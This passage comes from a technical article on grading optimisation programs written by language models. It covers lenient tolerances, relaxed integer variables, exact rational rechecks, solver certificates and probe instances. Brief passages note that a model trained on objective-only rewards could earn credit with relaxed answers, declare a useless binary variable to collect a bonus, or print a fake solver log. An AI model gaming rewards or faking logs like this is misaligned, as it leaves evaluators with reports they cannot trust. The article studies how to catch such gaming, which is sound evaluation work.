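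Guan and colleagues train with a fairly strict tolerance but evaluate with a loose one, citing Huang and colleagues as the precedent. *ORLM* gives no tolerance when it describes the metric. At a 5% tolerance, the relaxed answer to Guan and colleagues' golf-cart example passes, although they use the example to explain that the choice between integer and continuous variables can change the answer. An answer passes if either its relative or its absolute error is within the tolerance, so the test is even looser for small objective values. If the smallest possible share of late deliveries is 0.20 and the relaxation gives 0.16, the relative gap is 20%, but the answer passes because the absolute error is only 0.04.

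These rules affect a large share of the problems. Lu and colleagues found integer variables in 99% of the problems in MAMO EasyLP, a widely used set of simple modelling tasks, despite the "LP" in its name. The share is about 80% in their own benchmark and 38% in both NL4OPT and MAMO ComplexLP. These figures are upper limits on how often a missing integer type could change the optimal value, since many of the problems may have no integrality gap. The published accuracy scores don't separate passes that depend on the lenient rule from the rest.

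### The case for ignoring variable types

Researchers adopted the lenient rules because many word problems don't make clear whether a quantity has to be whole. Lu and colleagues noticed during evaluation that ambiguous wording made it hard for language models to choose between integer and continuous variables. Liu and colleagues add that human experts have the same difficulty. Chen and colleagues reviewed the problems where such errors occurred and found that the variables typically represented time or similar quantities, which could reasonably be integer or continuous.

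This is a serious argument, because the score can depend partly on whether the model's answer fits an assumption that the problem never mentioned. If a workshop has to divide its week between two products, 17.5 hours on one of them is a sensible answer, but a strict grader would reject it if the person who prepared the stored value assumed whole hours.

The same question arises with food. A problem in MIND-Bench asks for the cheapest mixture of three grains that gives a sheep enough of four nutrients. If the amounts can be fractional, the best daily mixture is about 0.60 pounds of the first grain, 2.01 of the second and 0.54 of the third, and it costs $148.61 at the prices given. If the farm could use only whole pounds, the best mixture would be two pounds of the first grain and one of the third, for $178. Allowing fractions is the natural reading, and Liu and colleagues count this problem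 among those with clear variable types. But if a similar problem mentioned one-pound bags without saying whether the farm could keep a half-used bag for the next day, both answers would be defensible, and the fractional one would cost 16.5% less.

Continuous variables can also be harmless when the items are indivisible. For the four-machine problem, Chen and colleagues print a generated program that declares the set-up decisions as binary and the numbers of units as continuous. Its optimal plan still has 1,200 and 800 units, because the demand and the machines' maximum outputs are whole numbers. A grader that required integer types for the units would reject this correct answer.

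The argument is strongest for problems that someone has reviewed. It doesn't cover a machine's set-up or a plane trip, since no reasonable reading of those problems allows 8/9 of a set-up or half a trip. A rule that ignores every type error accepts these fractional answers along with the ambiguous ones.

### Programs that receive the same score

Suppose three programs solve the four-machine problem. The first uses continuous variables for the units and binary variables for the set-ups, as in Chen and colleagues' example. The second makes the set-ups continuous by mistake. The third does so deliberately because the relaxation is quicker to solve. All three pass with a tolerance of 1%. They also pass under Lu and colleagues' rule, because replacing the continuous set-ups with integers gives 37,000. However, only the first program's plan is usable, because the other two leave machine A partly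 set up.

The rule therefore measures whether a model's formula is right apart from its variable types. That can be reasonable in a study of language understanding, but a pass is weak evidence that the submitted program returns a plan anyone could carry out. Li and colleagues' experts found that a correct value can also hide other errors.

The effect on training is partly inferred. Guan and colleagues' training method generates eight answers to each problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If two answers differ only in their variable types and the integrality gap is zero, they receive the same reward, so training on that problem does not favour the integer version. The time limit could even favour the relaxation, because Guan and colleagues stop each program after ten seconds. On a hard problem with no gap, the integer program might time out and receive nothing for its answer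 while the relaxed one finishes and receives full marks. If a developer used a type-lenient rule as the reward, the same would be true of problems with large gaps.

Lu and colleagues did not use their rule in this way, because they trained their models on worked examples. Chen and colleagues describe a reward that compares objective values without allowing for variable types. It gives 0.5 points for the right format, 1 for code that runs and 2 for a value within 0.01 of the stored one. A relaxed answer to the tyre problem would earn 1.5 points, compared with 3.5 for a correct one.

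In a second stage of training, Chen and colleagues add one point if the answer is correct and the model uses a more advanced technique. They detect the technique from the LP file, a text file in which the solver writes out the model it received. Binary variables, big-M constraints and nonlinear formulas all qualify. On the path problem, a program with binary variables would therefore score 4.5 points and a relaxed program 3.5, so the bonus rewards integrality even though both programs give the correct value of 1.

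The bonus doesn't cover general integer variables, such as the numbers of plane and truck trips. A program could presumably also earn the point by declaring a binary variable that has no effect on the answer. Adding the second stage raised accuracy on IndustryOR from 27% to 33% and on MAMO ComplexLP from 55.0% to 62.1%. Since the evaluation ignored type errors, these gains don't show whether the model got better at choosing variable types.

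There is some evidence that a model can learn variable types from objective values alone. Guan and colleagues had two mathematics graduate students examine a model's answers from before and after training to 516 problems in OptiBench, another modelling benchmark. The number of answers with variable errors, which include missing integer types and wrong bounds, fell from 34 (6.59%) to 4 (0.78%). The training tolerance of 10⁻⁴ probably helped, because a relaxed answer to a problem like the golf-cart one would have earned no reward for its value.

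The published percentages suggest that each answer went into only one category, so an answer with a relaxed variable and another error may have been counted only under the other error. Even so, the fall is large enough to be evidence that objective-only rewards teach something about variable types. They probably teach a model to declare integer variables when relaxing them would change the objective value. It is unknown whether the model also learns to do so when the relaxed and integer problems have the same optimal value.

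### The integer-objective test

A grader that receives only the objective value can still reject some relaxed answers. If every variable in the objective must be a whole number and every coefficient is one, the objective value must be whole too, which rules out the triangle's 1.5 and the golf course's 28.57 carts. This check requires the problem's coefficients and variable types, but not the submission's variable values.

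The test can be stricter if the coefficients are all multiples of some number s, because every possible total is then also a multiple of s. In the four-machine problem, the unit costs are 20, 24, 16 and 28 yuan and the set-up costs are 1,000, 920, 800 and 700. All eight are multiples of 4, so any plan with whole units and whole set-ups costs a multiple of 4. The relaxed total of 36,888.89 fails this test. It still fails if the program rounds it to 36,889, but passes if the program cuts off the decimals, because 36,888 is a multiple of 4. The same test works for costs in dollars and cents, where s is 0.01 or a multiple of it, but a step as small as 0.01 rules out few values.

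The test has to allow for round-off, which can change the objective by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, just as it can for a constraint. For the golf carts, this is 0.00002 at a tolerance of ε = 10⁻⁵, so a reported 28.99999 is acceptable.

The common factor s also gives a better tolerance for comparing the reported value with the stored one. Different totals are at least s apart, so a grader that requires the exact optimum can accept any error below s/2, provided round-off is also below s/2. For the tyre problem, the error must be below half a trip, which rules out 25. A 5% tolerance allows an error of 1.3 trips, so it would accept 25.

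The integer-objective test alone misses the relaxed solution to the tyre problem, because its total, 25, is an integer. The test also does not apply if the objective contains a quantity that can be fractional, such as litres of fuel.

### Comparison with the relaxation's value

The benchmark's author can solve the reference model with and without its integer requirements and store both optimal values. The grader then flags any submission whose value matches the relaxation's optimum but not the integer optimum, such as 25 for the tyre problem. The two optima must be further apart than the combined tolerances of the two comparisons, or one value could match both.

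A match is strong evidence of what went wrong, since few other mistakes would give 36,888.89 for the four-machine problem. A mismatch is much weaker evidence against this error, because the relaxation's value depends on how the submission writes the constraints. The natural constraint for machine A limits its output to 900 times its set-up variable. Another program might limit the output to 900 separately and use 2,000, the total demand, as the big-M coefficient for every machine. Both versions give 37,000 with binary set-ups, but the second gives 36,080 when relaxed, which would not match if the grader had stored only 36,888.89. A program that relaxes only some of the integer variables can also give a different value.

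A one-sided tolerance catches these cases without a list of relaxed values. If 37,000 is the proven minimum, no valid plan can cost less, apart from round-off. The grader can accept submissions that are 1% or 5% more expensive, to allow for solvers that stop early, and still reject anything noticeably cheaper. For a maximisation problem, the directions are reversed. Accepting every value at least as good as the stored one would be a mistake, because relaxed answers always meet that condition.

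A flagged answer should not fail automatically if the problem's wording allows fractions. Whoever prepares the benchmark can decide this for each problem. Huang and colleagues' rule already allows several correct values per problem, so the grader could accept both $148.61 and $178 for an ambiguous question about bags of grain, but only 26 for the tyre problem. This would allow reasonable readings, as Lu and colleagues intended, while still rejecting fractional trips.

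None of these checks works when the integrality gap is zero. The grader then needs the variables or the program itself, so it can add a constraint that creates a gap or compare the model's structure with a reference.

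## How to check a returned solution

A grader that receives the variables can work out for itself whether they form a valid solution and what that solution costs. The exact recheck does this in five steps:

1. Require the integer variables as integers, or accept values within a stated absolute tolerance and record the largest deviation.
2. Replace the integer variables by their rounded values.
3. Test every constraint of the original problem on these values in rational arithmetic.
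4. If a constraint fails and the problem has continuous variables, fix the integer variables and solve for the rest.
5. Recompute the objective and ignore the reported one.

These steps show whether a solution is feasible. Showing that it is optimal takes far more work.

### A mixed problem in five steps

Suppose a firm must send exactly 1 tonne of parcels. A van costs $50 and carries up to 0.3 tonnes, and the post costs $200 per tonne. With n vans, y tonnes sent by van and w tonnes sent by post, the problem is:

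minimise 50n + 200w

subject to y + w = 1 and y ≤ 0.3n, with n a whole number and no variable negative.

The best plan fills three vans with 0.9 tonnes and posts the other 0.1, for $170. The relaxation hires 3⅓ vans and costs $166.67.

This code stores the problem and runs the recheck:

```
from fractions import Fraction as F

integers = ["n"]
cost = {"n": "50", "w": "200"}
rows = [({"y": "1", "w": "1"}, "=", "1"),
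        ({"y": "1", "n": "-0.3"}, "<=", "0"),
        ({"n": "1"}, ">=", "0"),
        ({"y": "1"}, ">=", "0"),
        ({"w": "1"}, ">=", "0")]

def total(coeffs, x):
    return sum(F(c) * x[v] for v, c in coeffs.items())

def broken(x):
    for coeffs, sense, rhs in rows:
        d = total(coeffs, x) - F(rhs)
        if (sense != ">=" and d > 0) or (sense != "<=" and d < 0):
            return True
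    return False

def recheck(answer):
    x = {v: F(value) for v, value in answer.items()}
    worst = max(abs(x[v] - round(x[v])) for v in integers)   # step 1
    if worst > F("0.00001"):
        return "not whole", worst
    for v in integers:
        x[v] = F(round(x[v]))                                # step 2
    if broken(x):                                            # step 3
        x = solve_rest(x, max_move=F("0.001"))               # step 4
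        if x is None or broken(x):
            return "infeasible", worst
    return total(cost, x), worst                             # step 5
```

The function solve_rest stands for an exact linear-programming solver. It keeps the integer variables fixed and lets each continuous variable move by at most 0.001 tonnes (1 kg). If no solution exists within those limits, it returns None.

Suppose a solver returns n = 3.000002, y = 0.9000006 and w = 0.0999994, with a cost of $169.99998. The deviation in step 1 is 0.000002, which is within the tolerance, and step 2 sets n to 3. Three vans can carry only 0.9 tonnes, so step 3 finds an overload of 0.0000006 tonnes, or 0.6 grams. Step 4 moves those 0.6 grams to the post, giving y = 0.9 and w = 0.1. Step 5 calculates a cost of exactly $170.

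The table adds four other submissions.

| Submission | n | y | w | Reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer solver's output | 3.000002 | 0.9000006 | 0.0999994 | $169.99998 | Valid, costs $170 |
| Relaxed solution | 3.333333 | 1 | 0 | $166.67 | Fails step 1 with a deviation of 0.333333 |
| Relaxed solution, vans rounded down | 3 | 1 | 0 | $150 | Fails step 4, because the vans are 100 kg overloaded |
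| Best plan, reported with the relaxation's cost | 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | $166.67 | Valid, costs $170 |
| Everything by van | 4 | 1 | 0 | $200 | Valid, costs $200 |

The plan with four vans costs $30 more than necessary, but the recheck accepts it because it is feasible. Only a comparison with the optimum would reveal the extra cost.

### Whole numbers and rounding

Requiring integers in the output takes one line in the task's instructions. The program then has to round its own values, and if it truncates 2.9999999 to 2, the later steps test the plan with 2. The main risk of a false rejection is the trivial one that a strict file reader may refuse 3.0 because it expects 3.

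The code accepts values within 10⁻⁵ of an integer, which matches the defaults of Gurobi and CPLEX, but it can still reject a sound solution that presolve has pushed slightly past the limit. Loosening the tolerance to 10⁻⁴ does little harm, because the grader then tests the rounded values, which must form a valid plan whatever the tolerance. The recorded deviation helps an auditor tell likely round-off, such as 0.000002, from larger deviations, such as 0.333333. Converting the values to fractions also catches NaN and infinity, because Python raises an error for both.

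Step 1 can't detect a relaxed solution whose values happen to be whole numbers. Such a solution is correct, though the program that produced it may still be wrong.

Rounding takes almost no time and rejects nothing by itself. It removes the advantage a big-M model can gain from a yes-or-no variable of 0.00001, but it can also push a good solution just over a limit, as it did with the vans. The safe-rounding bound rules this out in a problem with only integer variables and moderate coefficients. With continuous variables, the grader needs step 4.

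### Constraints in rational arithmetic

Step 3 catches missing constraints, wrong coefficients and badly rounded plans, as long as the grader uses its own copy of the problem rather than the submission's model. Rational arithmetic stores 0.3 as 3/10 and adds no rounding error.

Even in the van problem, a test with zero tolerance rejects the best plan for loading 0.9 tonnes into three vans, because Python calculates 0.3 × 3 as 0.8999999999999999 in ordinary double precision.

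Adding a tolerance fixes this but makes the verdict depend on the units. Gleixner (2024) gives SCIP's rule for a constraint a·x ≤ b in a set of lecture slides:

(a·x − b) / max(|b|, 1) ≤ ε.

The van constraint, y − 0.3n ≤ 0, has a right-hand side of 0, so the divisor is 1. After rounding, the overload is 0.0000006 if the model is in tonnes, which is within a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. If the model is in kilograms, the same overload is 0.0006, which exceeds the tolerance. Gleixner notes that all the usual tolerance rules depend on scaling. An exact test gives the same result in both units.

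Exact tests can also reject correct solutions, because storing a decimal as a double can change its value slightly. The code keeps the coefficients as text because F("0.3") is exactly 3/10, whereas F(0.3) is the nearest double-precision number, which is slightly smaller. Continuous variables have the same problem. The double closest to 0.9 is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ too large, so the best plan fails step 3 if the program returns doubles but passes if it returns the text "0.9". Step 4 is therefore a routine part of grading mixed problems.

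A grader can fix some of these failures without a solver, for example by replacing each continuous value with a nearby fraction that has a small denominator. *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* uses this technique to recover exact solutions of linear programs. In Python, `limit_denominator(1000)` turns 0.9000006 into 9/10 and 0.0999994 into 1/10, which repairs the van plan. The technique works only if the true values are simple fractions, and the grader has to test the constraints again afterwards.

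Rational arithmetic is slower than double precision, but a grader needs only one pass through the constraints for each submission. A solver that checks many candidates needs something faster. *A Computational Status Update for Exact Rational Mixed Integer Programming* (Eifler and Gleixner, 2021) describes a shortcut for an exact version of SCIP. For a constraint a·x ≥ b, the solver calculates the left-hand side s in double precision, along with a bound μ on the round-off error. The constraint certainly holds if s − μ ≥ b and certainly fails if s + μ < b. The solver uses exact arithmetic only when neither condition is met, which Eifler and Gleixner found mainly happens for constraints whose two sides are equal.

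### Solving for the continuous variables

Several modelling systems already fix the integer variables and solve again, usually to find out how the optimal objective value would change if a constraint changed slightly. GAMS solvers do this by default, according to the forum post *MIP solution and final solve are different*. The code in JuMP's *Computing the duals of a mixed-integer program* fixes the binary variables at their solution values, removes the binary requirement and solves the resulting linear program. It does not round the values first, so a grader that copies it has to add that step. AIMMS's *MIP Postsolve* offers versions with and without rounding.

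This step also reveals small flows through closed facilities. It requires solving one linear program per submission, or none if every variable is an integer.

Without the limit on how far the continuous variables may move, the grader would take the plan with three overloaded vans, move 100 kilograms to the post and return the optimal plan, giving the program credit for the grader's work. A program could even pass by returning three vans and leaving the other values at zero. But if the limit is too tight, the grader will reject sound solutions in models with large coefficients, where a small rounding can require a larger adjustment. The best limit is too small to matter to anyone using the plan, such as a kilogram of parcels.

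AIMMS warns that in a few special cases, fixing the integer variables can make a feasible model infeasible. The solver's integer values were then unusable, even though the model has other solutions. Rejecting the submission is correct, but the program's only mistake may have been trusting its solver. The grader's author can investigate with *problem.fixMIPEntities*, a function for FICO's commercial solver Xpress, which fixes the integer variables so that the author can then search for a minimal set of conflicting constraints. If that set contains very large coefficients, the problem's formulation may be at fault.

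A linear-programming solver can also wrongly report that no solution exists. In *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting*, Casablanca, Sidaway and colleagues (2026) tested several solvers on a family of linear programs with large coefficients. All the problems have solutions, but Gurobi reported every one as infeasible and HiGHS could not handle the coefficients.

Casablanca and colleagues' own program, Delpi, runs the simplex method in floating-point arithmetic and then checks the result in rational arithmetic. If the check fails, Delpi tries again with higher precision and smaller tolerances. They prove that this process always ends. Delpi keeps an exactly feasible solution, whose cost is an upper limit on the minimum cost. It also keeps a proven lower limit, and stops once the two limits differ by no more than δ, an amount the user chooses. Setting δ to 0 requires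 the exact optimum.

With δ at 0, Delpi solved all 69 problems. SoPlex, the exact linear-programming solver that comes with SCIP, solved 47 in its default exact mode and 31 in another. GLPK's exact mode solved none within six hours. The comparison includes only problems that at least one solver could solve. The researchers chose this family of problems because it is numerically difficult, so most graders will never see failures on this scale. A sensible compromise is to use an ordinary solver for step 4 and run an exact one before rejecting an answer.

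### Recomputing the objective

Step 5 needs only one weighted sum. It catches bounds reported as costs, totals calculated before rounding, and values the program made up. It can't cause a false rejection by itself, because the grader never checks whether the reported total is right. A grader that did check, with zero tolerance, would reject the van solver's total of $169.99998.

If step 4 changed the continuous variables, the grader should also compare the objective before and after that step. According to the GAMS post, a difference usually points to a numerical problem in the model. For the vans the difference is a harmless 0.002 cents, but in a model with a trickle flow and an expensive alternative supplier, it could be most of the total cost.

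### False solutions in SCIP

*Analyzing the numerical correctness* also measured how often a solver accepts integer values that cannot pass steps 2 to 4. The researchers rounded and fixed the integer variables in SCIP's solutions, then solved for the continuous ones exactly. If this was impossible, they counted a solution error. They also checked SCIP's reasons for closing each part of the search, such as that it contained no solution or none better than the incumbent.

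The tests used 57 problems that are easy for ordinary SCIP and 50 chosen for their numerical difficulty. Each run had a three-hour limit, including the checks. The table gives the results for the problems in their original form. Shuffling the variables and constraints led to similar totals.

| | Easy problems | Difficult problems |
|---|---|---|
| Finished with no errors | 49 | 11 |
| Finished with at least one error | 2 | 20 |
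| Timed out with no errors | 6 | 14 |
| Timed out with at least one error | 0 | 5 |
| Finished problems with a solution error | 0 | 12 |
| Share of all decisions that were wrong | 0.0002% | 0.0054% |

On the easy problems, the recheck would have rejected none of SCIP's solutions. SCIP finished 31 of the difficult problems and accepted at least one false solution on 12 of them. The researchers had reduced SCIP to plain branch and bound, without features such as cutting planes, so the rates for the normal version may differ.

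The share of wrong decisions is tiny, but one can be enough to ruin the answer. On the problem ns1866531, SCIP made a single decision, accepting a solution with a value of 0 when the true optimum is 10. On bernd2, it reported about 11,209, compared with an exact optimum of about 113,091. On alu10_7, it reported 83, although exact calculation shows that no solution can cost less than 1,243,230. (The problem's designers built it to have no solution at all.)

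In two other cases, neos-1053591 and neos-1062641, SCIP's solution was false but its objective value was correct. A grader that compared only objective values would have accepted both.

Tightening SCIP's feasibility tolerance from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ prevented many solution errors but not all. It also corrected the single wrong decision on dano3_4, one of the two easy problems with errors. Answers still need checking, even when programs are told to use a tight tolerance.

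A program that stops early and returns a heuristic's solution probably runs a greater risk of rejection than one that finishes its search. Eifler and Gleixner took solutions from SCIP's floating-point heuristics on the same two sets of problems, rounded and fixed the integer variables, and solved for the remaining variables exactly. This produced a feasible solution 46.9% of the time on the easy set and 25.6% on the difficult one. Many of the heuristic solutions were early candidates, not final answers, so a grader should not expect to reject half of all submissions.

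Sometimes a good solution never reaches the grader. In the forum post *HiGHS (via JuMP) decides MIP solution to be infeasible*, a user describes a problem with only 13 variables. HiGHS's log shows an optimal solution with no violations, followed by an error message about a violation of 10⁻⁶ and a status of "Solve error". The user's program then had no solution to return. The integer solver and the final check may have used different tolerances, but the post contains no diagnosis. Turning off presolve and restarts made the error rarer. Such a failure is weak evidence of whether the program's model is correct, so the grader should log it separately from an infeasible answer.

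### Zero violation in a packing study

A grader could avoid rational arithmetic by requiring zero violation in double precision. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) applied this rule in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, where they used general-purpose solvers to look for better packings of circles, polygons and solids. They explain that nonlinear solvers can improve the objective by violating constraints within the allowed tolerance. Some of their improvements on earlier records were about as small as the usual tolerance of 10⁻⁶, so a check that allowed this tolerance could have produced false records.

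They took three steps to meet the rule:

- They set the solvers' tolerance to 10⁻⁸.
- They tightened the constraints in the model, so that a solution could violate the tightened version by 10⁻⁸ and still satisfy the original.
- They adjusted the result in high-precision arithmetic until it passed the double-precision check.

The adjustment for circles resembles step 4. The task is to place a given number of circles in a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Berthold and colleagues kept the centres fixed. They first changed all the radii by the same amount, as far as the constraints allowed, and then enlarged the circles one by one, starting with the smallest. A safety margin of 10⁻¹⁵ allowed for round-off. For 32 circles in a square of side 1, the final sum was 2.93957, compared with a previous best of 2.93794. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, 32 slightly oversized circles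 could add roughly 0.00003 to the sum, enough to change the last digits.

Berthold and colleagues stress that their check does not prove feasibility in exact arithmetic. In the van problem, it can go wrong in either direction. Double precision evaluates 0.9 + 0.1 as exactly 1, so the parcel total passes, although the exact sum of the stored numbers is slightly more than 1. The same plan fails the capacity test because of rounding in 0.3 × 3.

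People who know the rule in advance can leave a small margin, as Berthold and colleagues did. This works for inequalities, where a circle can be slightly smaller than necessary, but an equation such as y + w = 1 leaves no room for a margin. For linear problems with equations, the exact recheck is fairer, and its code is hardly longer.

### SCIP's exact mode

The exact recheck tests a solution after the solver returns it, but a program can also avoid false solutions by using an exact solver from the start. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025) introduced a mode that solves mixed-integer linear programs without numerical tolerances. The user turns it on by setting `exact/enabled` to true before loading the problem, and SCIP then reads decimals such as 0.3 as exact fractions. According to SCIP's *How to use the numerically exact solving mode*, the installed copy must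 include an exact linear-programming solver, such as SoPlex, and several libraries for exact arithmetic.

SCIP still does much of its computation in floating-point arithmetic, but rounds in a direction that keeps each bound valid. When a heuristic finds a promising solution, SCIP rounds the integer variables, fixes them, and solves for the remaining variables exactly, as in steps 2 and 4.

Hojny and colleagues compared SCIP's exact mode with ordinary SCIP on a standard set of benchmark problems, running each problem three times with a two-hour limit. Exact mode solved 161 runs to optimality, and ordinary SCIP solved 342. On the runs both solved, exact mode took 6.8 times as long on average. This fell to 3.6 times when ordinary SCIP ran without the features that exact mode doesn't yet support.

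### Certificates of optimality and infeasibility

A certificate is a record of a solver's reasoning that another program can check. For a linear program it can be very short. In the van problem, adding the constraints y + w = 1 and 0.3n − y ≥ 0 gives w + 0.3n ≥ 1. Multiplying by 500/3 gives

50n + 166.67w ≥ 166.67.

Since w can't be negative, the cost 50n + 200w is also at least $166.67. This proves the relaxation's optimum in two lines, without having to trust the solver that found the multipliers.

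Proving that no integer plan costs less than $170 requires two cases:

- If n ≤ 3, multiplying w + 0.3n ≥ 1 by 200 gives 200w + 60n ≥ 200. The cost is 10n less than the left-hand side, so it is at least 200 − 10n, which is at least $170.
- If n ≥ 4, the vans alone cost at least $200.

Every whole number falls into one of these cases, so the minimum is $170. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2017) introduced a file format called VIPR for such arguments. A VIPR file lists the constraints, the assumptions for each case and each inequality derived from them, so a simple program can check it line by line. A proof that a problem has no solution works the same way, except that every case ends in a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1.

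The van problem needs two cases, but a hard integer program can need millions. Cheung and colleagues point out that short certificates may not exist for some integer programs. In their tests, the solver solved 39 of the 57 easy problems both with and without writing a certificate. For those 39, writing the certificate raised the average time from 23 to 48 seconds, partly because the solver could use only some of its usual methods. Checking the certificate took 11.5 seconds. The average file was 77 MB, or 34 MB after a clean-up program removed unnecessary lines. On 17 of the 107 problems in the full test, the certificate reached the 10 GB limit before the solver finished.

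A certificate can expose faulty reasoning even when the answer is right. Eifler and Gleixner describe a problem that an older exact solver correctly declared infeasible, but the certificate revealed that the solver's argument was wrong.

SCIP 10 can write VIPR certificates too, but they don't cover presolve. The main certificate proves the result for the simplified problem, and a separate file lets a checker confirm that the final solution is feasible in the original one. If presolve wrongly removed a better solution, neither file would show it. Turning presolve off avoids this gap but slows the search. In Eifler and Gleixner's tests of an earlier version, exact presolve reduced the average solving time by 39% on the easy problems and 73% on the difficult ones.

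It is therefore impractical to prove optimality for every submission. Benchmark designers can instead prove each problem's optimum once and store it. The grader then runs the exact recheck and compares the recomputed cost with the stored one. A van plan that passes at $170 is confirmed optimal without a search. For problems that an exact solver can't finish, the designers can store a proven lower bound. If the relaxation's $166.67 were the only bound available, it would show that a plan costing $170 is at most 2% above the minimum.

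## How to check the program and choose test instances

A program that solves the relaxation can still return a correct plan, as it does on the path of three vertices, so a correct plan does not show that the program enforces integrality. An auditor who has the program can inspect the model it builds, read the solver's log, and run the program on instances where the relaxed and integer answers differ.

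### The model file

Most solvers can write the model they received to a text file, usually in the LP or MPS format. An LP file lists the integer variables under the heading "General" and the yes-or-no variables under "Binary". For the triangle, three names should appear under "Binary". If the file has neither heading, it describes a linear program, even if the comments in the code describe an integer one.

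A program can be correct even if its count of integer variables is low. Some programs declare a yes-or-no variable as an integer between 0 and 1, so the auditor has to add the binary and integer lists together. Others leave a quantity continuous because the constraints make it whole anyway, like the units in the four-machine problem. A program that builds up packing patterns solves many linear programs before its one integer program, so a file from an early solve has no integer variables. A program that uses dynamic programming has no model file at all.

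A high count can also mislead, because the file contains the problem but not the solver's settings. A program can declare every variable correctly and produce a correct file, then call `solve(relax=True)` or select HiGHS's simplex algorithm by name. It could also change the variable types after writing the file, or declare a binary variable that has no effect on the answer. The auditor should therefore check that the particular decisions that have to be whole are declared as integers, not just that the count is above zero.

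The best time to record the model is when the program calls the solver. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, describe a tool that intercepts this call and saves the model after all loops and pending changes have taken effect. Each later call produces a separate copy. If a program falls back on the relaxation after a timeout, the auditor would get one copy with integer variables and one without.

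If the submission includes a written mathematical model, the auditor can compare its variable types with those in the code. If they differ, one of them is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. In the sample answer to the tyre problem, the written model was wrong. Agreement is weak evidence that the types are correct, since the same language model usually wrote both and may have made the same mistake twice.

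### Status, bound and node count

A relaxed solve can also end with the status "optimal", and a status of "time limit" doesn't make the incumbent invalid, only unproven.

An integer solve normally ends with an incumbent whose objective value nearly equals the bound. A plain linear solve has no separate bound, but an interface may fill the bound field with the objective value, which makes the gap look like zero. A zero gap is therefore good evidence of an integer solve only if the log also shows an incumbent.

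The node count is the easiest of the three to misread. Take vertex cover on a complete graph of ten vertices, where every pair has an edge. A cover can leave out at most one vertex, because two missing vertices would leave the edge between them uncovered. A solver that notices this can add the constraint

x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀ ≥ 9,

which raises the relaxation's value from 5 to 9. The solver then finds the optimum at the root, the starting point of the search, without branching. A count of zero or one is perfectly sound here. A large count shows that the solver branched on something, but a program can still print the bound afterwards.

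The submitted program controls what it prints, so it could print a fake log. Instead of relying on the log, a grader can solve the saved model independently with ordinary settings. If the saved triangle model gives 2 but the program reported 1.5, the variable types are right and the fault is in the solver call or in how the program read the result. If the saved model also gives 1.5, it doesn't declare the variables as integers.

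### Vertex-cover probes

A probe instance is a test problem chosen so that a relaxed answer and a true integer answer differ visibly. The complete graph of ten vertices is a good one. Its relaxation sets every variable to ½ for a total of 5, while the optimum is 9. With n vertices, the two values are n/2 and n − 1, so the relative gap is

(n − 2) / (2(n − 1)),

which is 44% for ten vertices and approaches 50% as n grows. The relaxed total of 5 is a whole number, so the integer-objective test would not catch it, but no sensible tolerance would confuse 5 with 9.

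A cycle of 201 vertices is much less revealing. Its relaxation totals 100.5 and its optimum is 101, a gap of 0.5%, so a grader with a 1% tolerance accepts the relaxed answer. A program that rounds its total up reports the correct 101 without having found a cover. The gap for any odd cycle of n vertices is 1/(n + 1), so the same grader accepts the relaxed answer for every odd cycle of 99 or more vertices. A 201-vertex cycle is still useful for testing the grader, because an auditor can deliberately submit the relaxed answer and see whether it passes.

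The cycle and the complete graph work best together, because the cycle also exposes programs that round each half up to 1. Such a program chooses all 201 vertices of the cycle, almost twice the optimum. On the complete graph it chooses ten instead of nine, and on a complete graph of 200 vertices it would be only 0.5% above the optimum.

On a cycle of 200 vertices, a grader can't tell from the optimal value whether the code solved the relaxation or the integer program, because both give 100. When solving the relaxation, the solver may return every second vertex, which is a minimum vertex cover. Depending on its algorithm, it could instead assign one half to every vertex, but a grader can't rely on that.

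In many published problems, as in the even cycle, the relaxation already gives the integer optimum. *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reprints an NL4OPT problem about a fishery that transports its catch by dog sled or truck. A sled carries 100 fish per trip for $50, and a truck carries 300 for $100. The budget is $1,000, and there must be fewer sled trips than truck trips. Trucks carry more fish per dollar, so the relaxation chooses ten truck trips and no sled trips, for 3,000 fish, which is also the integer optimum. If the budget is $1,090, however, the relaxation chooses 10.9 truck trips, for 3,270 fish. This is 5.5% more than the 3,100 fish carried by the best integer plan, which has ten truck trips and one sled trip.

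Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, give a rough measure of how common such problems are. They solved the official reference models of 207 NL4OPT test problems with continuous variables and again with integer variables. For 71 problems, only the integer version gave the published answer. For another 118, the continuous version also gave it, either because the relaxed solution has the same value as the integer one or because the problem allows fractions. Neither version gave it for the other 18. On more than half of these problems, therefore, a correct value is no evidence that a program enforces integrality.

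For some problems, such as assigning workers to jobs, no choice of costs will create a gap, because of a property called total unimodularity.

### Fixed-cost probes

A fixed-cost probe should have a large capacity, since the capacity usually becomes the big-M coefficient. In the earlier example, a facility with M = 1,000,000 could supply 10 units for an opening cost of $0.01 instead of $1,000. That instance makes a poor probe, though, because a program can set M to the demand of 10, and the relaxation then opens the facility fully and gives the correct cost.

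The triangle also works here, with three sites that each cost $1,000 to open and three customers who each need 10 units. Each customer can be served by only two of the sites, a different pair for each customer, and delivery is free. Any two sites can serve everyone but one cannot, so the optimum is $2,000. Even with the tightest value of M, which is the 20 units a site could usefully supply, the relaxation opens half of each site and costs $1,500. If M is set to a larger site capacity, the relaxed cost is far lower.

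The auditor should run this probe with two capacities, because an honest integer program can also fail when M is very large:

| Program | Capacity 1,000 | Capacity 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct integer program | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Integer program with M equal to the capacity and a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ | $2,000, apart from round-off | Possibly $0.03 |
| Relaxed program with M equal to the capacity | $30 | $0.03 |
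| Relaxed program with the tightest M | $1,500 | $1,500 |

At the larger capacity, a value of 0.00001 for each site lets all 30 units through while the solver counts every site as closed. A result of $0.03 could therefore occur because the program dropped the integer types or because it relied on the solver's tolerance. Testing at the smaller capacity distinguishes between these two causes.

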